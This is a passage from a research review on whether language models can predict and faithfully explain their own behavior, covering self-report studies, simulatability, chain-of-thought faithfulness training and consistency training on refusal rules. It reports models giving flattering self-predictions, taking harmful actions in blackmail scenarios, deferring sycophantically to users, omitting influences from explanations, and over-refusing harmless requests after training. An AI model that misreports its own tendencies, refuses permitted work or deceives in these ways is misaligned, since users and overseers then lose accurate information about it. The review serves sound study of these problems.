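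Models' self-reports can be flattering and still be more accurate than their predictions for AI agents in general. In the cheating evaluation, self-reports were 2 points too low on average, while predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question, shown with the test items, as the best-calibrated way to ask. It removes most of the bias, but the average size of its error across all the evaluations was 0.27, about the same as the 0.25 for self-reports.

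Models' predictions about themselves may be flattering partly because of how they interpret the question. In preliminary data, 72% of individual answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question was about AI agents in general. A model that answers "I would not do that" may be stating a principle it endorses rather than predicting its behavior, though a user who relies on the answer as a prediction would be just as wrong.

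Models might also know their rates and hide them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a survey technique for embarrassing questions. A model gave only the number of behaviors on a list that it would engage in, and the list included the sensitive behavior only some of the time. The difference between the counts gives a rate for that behavior without the model stating it directly. These rates had zero correlation with actual behavior, which is some evidence against hidden knowledge.

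The wording of a question strongly affected the answers, though. When the researchers explained that the cheating evaluation counted how often a model chose a wrong answer to get points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%. The added detail seems to have made clear which answer would look bad, when it should have helped the model forecast its behavior.

### Larger models

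Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them with the smaller models, their self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a useful improvement is still possible. Reasoning improved some models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

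A correct "never" also earns no credit in the main score. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took none of the harmful actions in the blackmail scenarios and others like them, so there was no variation to predict and the researchers dropped those results. A denial from either model would have been accurate. But models that did take such actions also predicted rates near zero, so a user could not tell from a denial alone whether it was accurate.

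### Training a model on its own record

Models might be able to learn to predict their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions about behavior. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "Yes" to. The correct completion was the model's measured rate of "Yes" answers.

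The test used new categories of question and the acquiescence gap, which varies a lot between models. The gap is how much more often a model says it would do something when saying so means answering "yes" rather than "no". The first three columns of figures are correlations.

| Model | Predictions and behavior before training | New predictions and new behavior | New predictions and old behavior | Average change in the gap |
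|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict the gap better, some much more than others, but the training also changed the gap. Each model was trained on a record of how it behaved before that change. Qwen's new predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. The researchers say that the predictions of Llama, whose behavior changed most, also partly describe its old behavior, but their published figures suggest the opposite. One remedy would be to repeat the measurement and training until the model's behavior and predictions stop changing.

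The skill did not carry over broadly to the nine evaluations. After training, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias rose from 0 to 0.41. Its behavior had also become more like that of other models, which made it easier for anyone to predict. With that effect subtracted, the gain was 0.29 for Gemma and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. There was no consistent gain on sycophancy or factual knowledge.

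The researchers also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used, in which a model learns to predict features of its answer to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the training evidently did not teach it how it tends to behave, since the average correlation for its self-reports on the evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation rather than a finding. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its internal activity already contains the information that determines the answer, so training only has to connect that information to the report. But a rate across many situations follows from how the weights would respond to each one, and it may not be present anywhere while the model handles a single question. In that case, training could only teach the model a fact to look up,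 such as "for questions like these, say 83", which would not help with other kinds of question.

This would explain both results, but models reported planted preferences without being trained on reports. It therefore cannot be a complete explanation if it implies that models can never report a general tendency without such training. The researchers suggest checking whether a simple classifier can read a model's rates from its internal activity. If it can, the information is present and the difficulty is in reporting it.

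### Stated preferences and later conduct

Other studies have found that models' statements do predict their behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, which gave a ranking. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. The ranking from this advice correlated with the first ranking at 0.94 to 0.98.

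That is far higher than any result in *Strangers to Themselves*, but the two questions being compared are nearly the same. To measure preferences, the researchers asked which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". Someone who answered that sincerely would normally recommend the same recipient to a donor. The result shows that models judge the recipients consistently, but neither question asks a model to describe itself.

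The refusals are harder to explain this way. Models often declined to give advice, and all five declined more often when they had ranked a recipient low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the recipients they liked most, but in only 51% to 61% of those involving the recipients they liked least. A user who saw only one polite refusal could not notice these differences.

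Preferences had little effect on the quality of models' work. Slama and colleagues had models answer reading questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money to a particular recipient. One model got 89.5% right for the recipients it liked most and 88.9% for those it liked least. Another showed a similar effect, a third tended to do better for recipients it liked less, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no differences, but they used only ten recipients per model and could have missed small ones.

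They did not report whether one model's ranking predicts another's advice, which would be the equivalent of using other models' answers, but their data should be enough to check. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* gives a reason to expect that it would predict well, because it found that preferences about matters such as saving lives were "generally pretty similar across models". If the same is true of preferences about these recipients, the models whose accuracy shifted in opposite directions had expressed much the same preferences, and nobody could have told from their rankings which way each model's accuracy would shift.

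A model's consistent preference may also have no effect on its behavior when something depends on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of seven models' further choices between outcomes, but the study reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that preferences measured with standard tasks did not consistently account for models' behavior in strategic situations.

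### Explanations that help an observer

An explanation of a single decision may be more informative than a general prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other models act as observers and predict its decision about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets and usually differed from the original in one or two details.

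The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$G=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the observers' accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has supplied 10 of the 30 missing points, so $G$ is about 0.33. Across 18 models, $G$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, and every model's explanations helped on average.

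This study did include a version of the control with other models' answers. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, these substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. With GPT-5 models, for example, $G$ was 0.359 with their own explanations and 0.317 with the substitutes. A model's own explanation was still better in every family, by 0.017 to 0.043 in $G$. For an observer who is wrong 30% of the time without help, that is roughly one extra correct prediction in 100 cases.

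Some of the gain remains under this control, but most of it does not depend on a model explaining itself. It is less clear whether the small remainder is privileged self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. But the substitute explanation came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had not studied the first model's other decisions. An outsider who had seen a hundred of those decisions might explain the model better than it explains itself. The advantage would fit Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that properties of one answer are easier to report than general tendencies, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

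The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where $G$ averaged 0.06, compared with 0.43 for diabetes. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although an observer relying on that principle would have predicted that it would continue.

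Some failures to predict a model reflect its randomness rather than a bad explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests should allow for this randomness, and Mayne and colleagues did so for two models by running them repeatedly. Even an observer who knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 0.78. The score using its explanations was 0.36, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

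The observers in that study were AI models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. On average across the conditions, strong AI judges gained about 15 percentage points and weak ones about 30.

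Hong and Roth did not test explanations from other models, which could well have helped participants too. The questions were factual, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, so an explanation of one answer can supply facts that help with the next question, whoever wrote it. For example, one participant correctly used a detail about school lunch programs from the explanation, and that detail is as much information about schools as about GPT-4.

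People were hardly any better at predicting the model with the explanations, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of this increase may come from greater familiarity with the task, because they saw the explanations in the second phase.

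## Training models to explain their decisions accurately

Developers can use the same answer key to train every model on arithmetic, but explanations have no such key, because two graders can give a summary the same mark for different reasons. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) had to build separate training data for each model, because a change that sways one model may not affect another.

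The answer key for a model's explanations can also go out of date during training. If a developer trains a grading model to say "the earlier score lowered my mark," the training may also change how the model responds to earlier scores, because the same weights produce its marks and its explanations. The statement may no longer be true when training ends. *Strangers to Themselves* ran into this problem when training models on records of their own behavior.

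### Altered cases as a training signal

Researchers have no answer key for checking a model's explanations, so they train on simulatability, which is how well an observer that has read the explanation can predict the model's answer to an altered case. Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability in explanations that had not been trained for it. When the observer predicts correctly, training makes that kind of explanation more likely. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also trains on simulatability, but it trains the model's explanations and behavior together, which the next section covers.

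In two simpler versions, researchers can ask the model whether removing a particular sentence would change its answer, or check whether its explanation mentions the sentence only when removing it changes the answer. In any of these tests, a grader that always follows earlier scores can receive full reward by reporting that it does.

### Reasoning that admits to a hint

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the full method to a model's chain of thought. They trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion weights, on two-option questions about general knowledge, logic, ethics and law. In the main experiments they planted a cue in each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one answer, or a fake code comment marking an option as correct. Training then went as follows:

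1. The model reasons about the question with the cue and answers it, then does the same without the cue.
2. An observer reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the observer to the right prediction.
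4. Fine-tuning makes the successful reasoning more probable and the failed reasoning less probable.
5. The researchers collect new answers from the updated model and repeat the process, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L=-R\,\log p(r^{+},y^{+}\mid x)\;-\;0.4\,R\,\log\!\big(1-p(r^{-},y^{-}\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $r^{+}$ and $y^{+}$ are the successful reasoning and its answer, and $r^{-}$ and $y^{-}$ are the failed ones. The weight $R$ is 5 when the reasoning changed whether the observer was right, compared with an observer that saw only the answer.

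A model could help the observer on some questions by always claiming that the cue had swayed it. Hase and Potts therefore scored the reasoning by the geometric mean of two rates:

$$G=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of real influences that the observer detects, and a false alarm is an influence that it wrongly infers. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those rates imply that the score rose by about 58 points, so the published figures are not fully consistent, but the improvement is large either way. Describing the test to the largest Qwen3 model and asking it to reason accordingly raised its score by about 11 points, while training raised it by about 36.

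In one example, a woman has eaten a donut that her husband was saving, and the user thinks this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed that it was minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, said it would normally condemn this, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The new reasoning lets an observer predict what the model would answer if the user hadn't given an opinion. But the reasoning comes before the answer, so the model may have learned to decide differently, by reaching its own verdict first and then deferring to the user. That wouldn't make the reasoning false, because Hase and Potts tested it against the trained model's answers.

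The training was meant to change the explanations without changing how often cues swayed the model. This depended on the weight of 5, because a lower weight could make the model follow cues less often and a higher one more often. An observer that saw only the answers did no better after training, which suggests the gain came from the reasoning.

The method worked on new cues and new subjects, but it worked less well on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained the largest Qwen3 model on these cues directly. It learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favor of an answer.

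A second set of experiments used more varied changes instead of the cues, such as asking the same question about a different object. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the observer improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. The observer did not improve on a fifth set, which tested general knowledge. Training on one kind of change also didn't carry over to the other.

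A smaller experiment suggests why. When the researchers put the cue only in the altered question, the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it had not seen. It guessed which cue was coming, and when it guessed wrong, such as by discussing a code comment when the altered question mentioned a professor, its explanation didn't help the observer. A model can learn to explain the effect of a sentence in front of it much more easily than it can guess which of its habits an observer will need to know about.

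### Detecting an influence without mentioning it

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of experiments, without an observer. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, removed it, and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed, then trained the model to predict the result. Before training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, though the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer changed about half the time.

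They also trained models to describe what kind of text activates a particular feature inside the network, and to predict what happens to the answer if researchers replace some of the network's internal activity with activity from another prompt. The table shows how often predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right, including the new answer if there was one.

| Model making the prediction | After removing a hint | After replacing internal activity |
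|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Qwen's results | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Qwen's lead over Llama looks like privileged self-knowledge. In the hint task, it may come from self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues proposed to explain predictions of short answers. Qwen could work out what it would answer without the hint, whereas Llama had to learn what another model would answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation, because they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the original, which they kept fixed.

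Cheah and colleagues found that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it. They inserted either an arbitrary word or someone's opinion about the answer into questions. In one example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", which might make a model suspect Jordan of wanting the credit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between these reports and whether the answer had actually changed rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so if a model also said "Yes" half the time, a correlation of 0.55 would mean it was right about 78% of the time.

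When the researchers asked these trained models to explain their answers, the models still struggled to mention the influences they had learned to detect. They often wrote that the word had not affected their decision. The models had learned to answer one kind of question with one word, and nothing in the training connected that skill to writing explanations, so they were not necessarily hiding anything.

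Reinforcement learning did link what explanations mentioned to what had influenced the answer. Cheah and colleagues rewarded an explanation for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not. Always or never mentioning it would earn the reward only half the time. For inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The results for opinions are harder to use because the paper reports scores for reinforcement learning and the yes-or-no training that are identical to three decimal places. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which may leave a human reader with less to check.

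Training on one kind of insertion hardly carried over to the other. After training on arbitrary words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, but Qwen showed no such transfer. Training Llama on opinions didn't help it with words.

### Explaining behavior that moves

Cheah and colleagues labeled the influences using each model's decisions before training, and they acknowledge that those labels may have become outdated. They didn't measure how much the decisions changed, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the old decisions or the new ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models' behavior shifting toward the labels.

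Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, measured behavior again after training. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a cue, using labels from the original model throughout. In three separate experiments, the cues were hints on multiple-choice questions, the framing of a personal dispute, and the role a user claimed when making a request that the model might refuse. The researchers also penalized the model for moving away from its original answers:

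$$L=L_{\text{explanation}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{current}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{explanation}}$ measures how far the explanations are from the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. $D_{KL}$ is the divergence from the previous section on principles, applied here to whole answers.

The model's behavior still changed somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals. This is surprising, because every label described the old behavior. Without the penalty, the behavior changed much more, and the explanations matched the old behavior better.

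Guo and colleagues think the labels must agree well enough with the model's current behavior during training. When they randomly corrupted some labels, the explanations followed the current behavior only if at least about 70% of the labels were right. That threshold isn't general, because the effect persisted with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Another model's labels may be less harmful than random errors because they are coherent.

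Outdated labels about a model's behavior may matter less than they seem to if that behavior changes little during training. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found no significant difference when they periodically updated the labels during reinforcement learning. They trained three models on several kinds of question about their own answers, such as which of three edits would be most likely to change an answer. Overall scores improved for all three, and learning one kind of question sometimes helped with another. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, performance collapsed on kinds of question that weren't in the training examples.

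The models had a lot to learn about predicting their own behavior. In one example, a short misleading statement in the prompt changed their answer to an arithmetic problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that the statement would not affect their answer.

An explanation can be accurate without depending on the process it describes, a problem an earlier section called causal bypassing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with small models that learned to report the activity of a single neuron in their own network. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activity, reports on neurons in the later layers mostly did not reflect the change. The models had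 apparently learned to estimate the activity from other information.

Training on overwritten values as well fixed most of this and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar text. The improvement didn't carry over to neurons or layers not included in the training. Reporting one number is far simpler than explaining a decision, so an explanation that passes tests on familiar cases could easily have the same flaw.

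### Explanations that misled the better observers

The experiments with cues and insertions all start with something the researchers planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for odd behavior in models' replies to real users. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. It said that a function called with 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the highest was 11. An AI investigator edited the prompt and had Gemma answer each version repeatedly. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30, so the names had evidently misled Gemma.

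The researchers used thousands of such investigations to create two kinds of training data. The first kind showed a model its own earlier reply and a proposed edit, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the edit would change a particular behavior. The second kind trained it to write a full explanation with supporting experiments. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on each kind.

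The yes-or-no training substantially improved both models' performance on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which were not part of the training. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but had no training on the models' behavior. In another test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned about their own behavior and the other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself, although the same pair had shown one in Li and colleagues' hint task. The advantage may have been absent because long, open-ended replies are too hard for a model to simulate before answering "Yes" or "No".

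Training on full explanations was much less successful. Karvonen and colleagues gave a transcript to five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked them to predict the effects of edits with and without the model's explanation. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any of the observers. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Strong observers could already predict many results from the transcript, and the explanations misled them by confidently describing specific effects that were often wrong. A company that tested such explanations only with a weak observer would conclude that the training had worked.

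The hint tests show a similar problem. The researchers asked each model why it had given its answer and counted how often it attributed the answer to the planted hint. An accurate model would mention the hint as a reason only when the hint had changed its answer.

| Model and cue | Before training: cited a cue that mattered | Before training: cited one that didn't | After training: cited a cue that mattered | After training: cited one that didn't |
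|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% | 1% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint on a knowledge question | 9% | 1% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint on a knowledge question | 38% | 3% | 70% | 29% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations reported the cue's influence about equally often whether or not the cue had affected its answer. Testing only the cases where the cue mattered would therefore make the model seem much more honest than before. The copy trained on yes-or-no questions distinguished between these cases. It predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was not. As in Cheah and colleagues' experiments, answering a direct question and writing an accurate explanation were separate skills.

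The larger model learned to tell when a user's opinion mattered. But on knowledge questions, the main change was that it cited the hint more often, both when this was correct and when it was not, so its overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

This result doesn't show that explanation training must fail. The models learned by copying an investigator's reports, which Karvonen and colleagues think were often partly wrong or incomplete. The reports also included measurements, such as how often an error disappeared after a particular edit. A model that learns to write such reports without running the experiments has to guess these, and the format encourages it to state its guesses as findings. Having an observer reward the model, as in Hase and Potts' method, might discourage this. But that method gained only about 2 points on varied changes, so there is little evidence yet that it would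 solve the problem.

The observers' scores may also miss some of what the models learned. On investigations with a single clear cause, the trained models named that cause more often than the untrained ones. Karvonen and colleagues consider this result preliminary, because the same automated process produced the training data and the test.

### From planted hints to general claims

The studies differ in how far the researchers tested what the models had learned and whether they checked it against the trained model's own behavior.

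| Study | What the model learned to give | What the test held out | Did the researchers measure behavior again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts | Reasoning that reveals a cue's effect | New questions, cues and subjects | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint or altering internal activity | New questions and internal features | No, the original model stayed the target |
| Cheah and colleagues | A mention of an insertion that mattered | New subjects and the other kind of insertion | Unclear |
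| Guo and colleagues | The effect of removing a cue | New questions and newly trained behavior | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Answers to several kinds of question about its behavior | New subjects and other kinds of question | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A "Yes" or "No" about an edit, or a full explanation | New investigations, another source of prompts, and hints | No, but a variant that kept behavior nearly fixed did no better |

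Transfer was strongest where the question specified which change to consider. To make an accurate general claim such as "I weigh both sides," a model has to find the influences without that help and summarize their effects over many cases, most of which it has not seen. Training on hints mostly teaches it to look for a conspicuous sentence in the prompt and judge whether it changed one answer. The model could become very good at this and still fail to report that it tends to favor whichever argument comes last.

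Weighing both sides also means responding to reasons against an answer, but Hase and Potts' training did little to improve explanations involving cues of that kind. If a model reports the considerations that made it more likely to reach a conclusion but leaves out those that made it less likely, its account of how it weighed them will be one-sided even if every statement in it is true.

Rewarding a model for explanations that help an observer predict its behavior would probably not preserve a phrase like "I weigh both sides," because it is too vague to help. Training should favor a more specific explanation, such as "I usually side with the user unless a number contradicts them," if it is true and the altered cases test it.

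None of these studies trained a model to write one general description and then scored that description on hundreds of unseen cases. The attribute-weight training in the shopper experiments comes closest, but the researchers had already listed the five attributes that could matter. Researchers could test a description of how a model weighs arguments by giving it to an observer without the individual explanations. The observer would then predict how the model's verdicts change when a strong argument is removed from either side.

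## Making words and behavior agree, and when the repair is honest

Suppose a developer finds that a model describes itself as open-minded but usually grows more certain of whatever it thought first. The developer could train the model to admit the habit, train it out of the habit so that the description becomes true, or do some of each. The methods in the previous section dealt only with explanations, mostly of single decisions.

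Whether to change a model's behavior or its description of that behavior depends on the behavior. A model that refuses to be argued out of the boiling point of water only needs a more accurate description, but a grader that follows a made-up score should stop following it. Agreement between words and behavior cannot show which change is right, because a model that gives in to every user and says so is already consistent. Changing behavior also takes more than asking. For example, telling models to think critically hardly reduced their drift toward their starting view.

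### A reward for agreement

*Self-CTRL* presents a training method that covers all three choices. The model answers a general question about itself, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination. In a separate conversation, it replies to a request of that kind. Neither conversation includes the answer from the other. A consistency score, written $\phi$, is high when the description fits the reply and low when it doesn't.

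At each step, the model writes several candidate descriptions and several candidate replies. The researchers score each description against the model's most probable reply, and each reply against its most probable description. Reinforcement learning then makes the candidates with better scores more probable. The quantity that training reduces is

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{behavior}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

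where each of the two losses falls as candidates of that kind earn higher consistency scores. The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets the direction of the repair. At 0, training changes the descriptions, at 1 it changes the replies, and at 0.5 it changes both. When training targets only one side, a penalty holds the other close to where it started.

They first tried the method on a task where a description can be exactly right. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write out the flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the training text also gave the probability. For the other half it gave only flips, so the model could learn to imitate those coins but never saw their probabilities stated. The researchers then trained for consistency on 40 of them. The model stated a probability of heads $p$, and the score was the average log-probability that $p$ assigned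 to a string of the model's own flips, with $h$ heads and $t$ tails:

$$\phi=\frac{h\ln p+t\ln(1-p)}{h+t}$$

If 70 of 100 flips are heads, a model that states a 0.7 chance of heads scores −0.61, while stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The true share of heads scores best, so the model gains nothing by hedging or exaggerating.

The researchers measured the accuracy of the model's reports with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports that are no better than giving the average probability for every coin. $R^2$ rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins when the reports were compared with the model's own flips. It rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins held out of the consistency training. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.62 means little with so few coins.

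The model had therefore learned more than 40 numbers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models cannot readily report a general rate. Coins may be an easy exception, because the model needs something like the probability for every flip it writes. It has no similar need to work out how often it refuses requests about privacy.

### Rules about refusing

The researchers next applied the method to refusals, for which nobody can compute the right description. They used 756 requests written to test safety, grouped by topics such as privacy and hostile communication. For each group, Llama stated in two or three sentences what it would and would not write, and under which conditions. Eight copies of Llama, acting as jurors, then judged whether a reply complied with the stated rule. The researchers told four of them to favor a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four to reject one. All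 eight should reach the same verdict if the rule is precise, so disagreement suggests that it is vague.

To test whether the rules were informative, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 400 borderline requests and predict, with and without the stated rule, which ones Llama would refuse. They scored the rules by normalized simulatability gain, which Mayne and colleagues used for explanations of single decisions. If the rule raises Gemini's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90, the gain is $0.30/0.40=0.75$, so the rule removes three quarters of Gemini's errors. A negative gain means Gemini predicted better without the rule.

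In another test, Gemini read a stated rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was true. The table also shows how often Llama complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and how often it refused harmless requests from real users.

| What training changed | Simulatability gain | Refused when its rule implied refusal | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
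|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15% | 1% or 3% |
| Descriptions | 0.81 | 92% | Fell less than with behavior training | 3% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Training made the descriptions far more useful. Gemini predicted about 73% of Llama's responses correctly without a rule, so the gains imply that training raised its accuracy with the rule from about 71% to 95%.

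The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because a model can raise its score on this test by switching to rules that are easy to keep. Gemini wrote the requests from Llama's rules, and those rules had changed. After explanation training, Llama's rule on privacy was that it would not explain how to commit identity theft, and Gemini tested it by asking how to get a stranger's Social Security number. Most chatbots would refuse that. After behavior training, the rule was that Llama would not produce identification numbers, and Gemini asked for a sample passport number for a made-up Canadian, which a sensible model might well provide.

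The 400 fixed requests do not have this flaw, but if Llama complied with most of them, the trained rules may have helped Gemini mainly by implying that anything short of an extreme request was acceptable. Replacing every rule with "I comply with nearly all requests like these" would show how much the rules' details contributed.

Behavior training made Llama much safer on HarmBench, but its stated rules did not help Gemini predict its replies. Gemini was right 78.5% of the time without the rule and about 72% of the time with it, calculated from the published gain. The researchers think the untrained rules were so vague that training pushed the replies toward general caution, which Gemini could already anticipate. They also point out that the gain shrinks when replies become easier to predict without the rule, even if predictions with it are no worse. If accuracy with the rule stays at 0.90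 while accuracy without it rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the gain falls from 0.75 to 0.50. This effect cannot make the gain negative, so the rules must have misled Gemini in some cases.

The stated rule may not have contributed much to the behavior training either. As a control, the researchers trained a model by rewarding replies that a copy of Llama would endorse without being given any stated rule. On the requests that Gemini wrote from the rules, this model did slightly better than the one trained to follow its own stated rules. A developer who sees this kind of improvement could have a safer model but wrongly believe that its stated principles now govern its behavior.

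After behavior training, Llama refused 10% of 300 harmless requests, up from 1% or 3% (the paper gives both as the starting point). The researchers call this a small shift, but it may not seem small to users whose harmless questions are refused. Without safeguards, refusals could have risen much further, since a model that claims to refuse everything and does so is also consistent. The researchers prevented this by rewarding replies that engaged with the request unless the rule called for refusal, and by continuing to train the model on ordinary instructions.

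### When a rule fits everything

In early versions of the method, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. A model can refuse a question about lock-picking and call that safe, or answer it and call that safe because most locksmiths' customers are honest. Both replies fit the principle, so it scores high on consistency but gives the user no information about which one the model will give.

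The coins show why vagueness helped in one experiment and not in the other. The probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1, so a claim that suits both equally well can give each only 0.5, and it loses to a sharper claim that is right. The jurors judged whether a reply satisfied the rule, and refusing and complying can both fully satisfy the same rule. The researchers had wanted jurors to estimate how probable each reply was under the rule, but the estimates hardly varied, so the researchers had them judge only whether the reply satisfied it. They call this the method's biggest limitation. To compensate, they asked for concrete criteria and grouped the requests so that Llama could not give one general answer to all of them.

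A rule can also be specific without addressing the question. In one published example, a user whose company founders keep clashing asks for a policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. Llama wrote the policy both before and after explanation training. The trained model's rule for requests about human control over AI was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. All eight jurors found the reply consistent with this rule, although they were instructed to reject any rule that addressed a different topic. The rule is precise and true, but a user would learn from it only by noticing what it omits.

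Agreement also means little when the behavior barely varies. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all training requests, so a vague rule and a precise one fit its replies equally well. Its consistency score started high and rose further with training, yet its rules helped an observer very little. Anyone who trains a model this way needs both requests that the rule should permit and requests that it should rule out.

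### Training on principles and character

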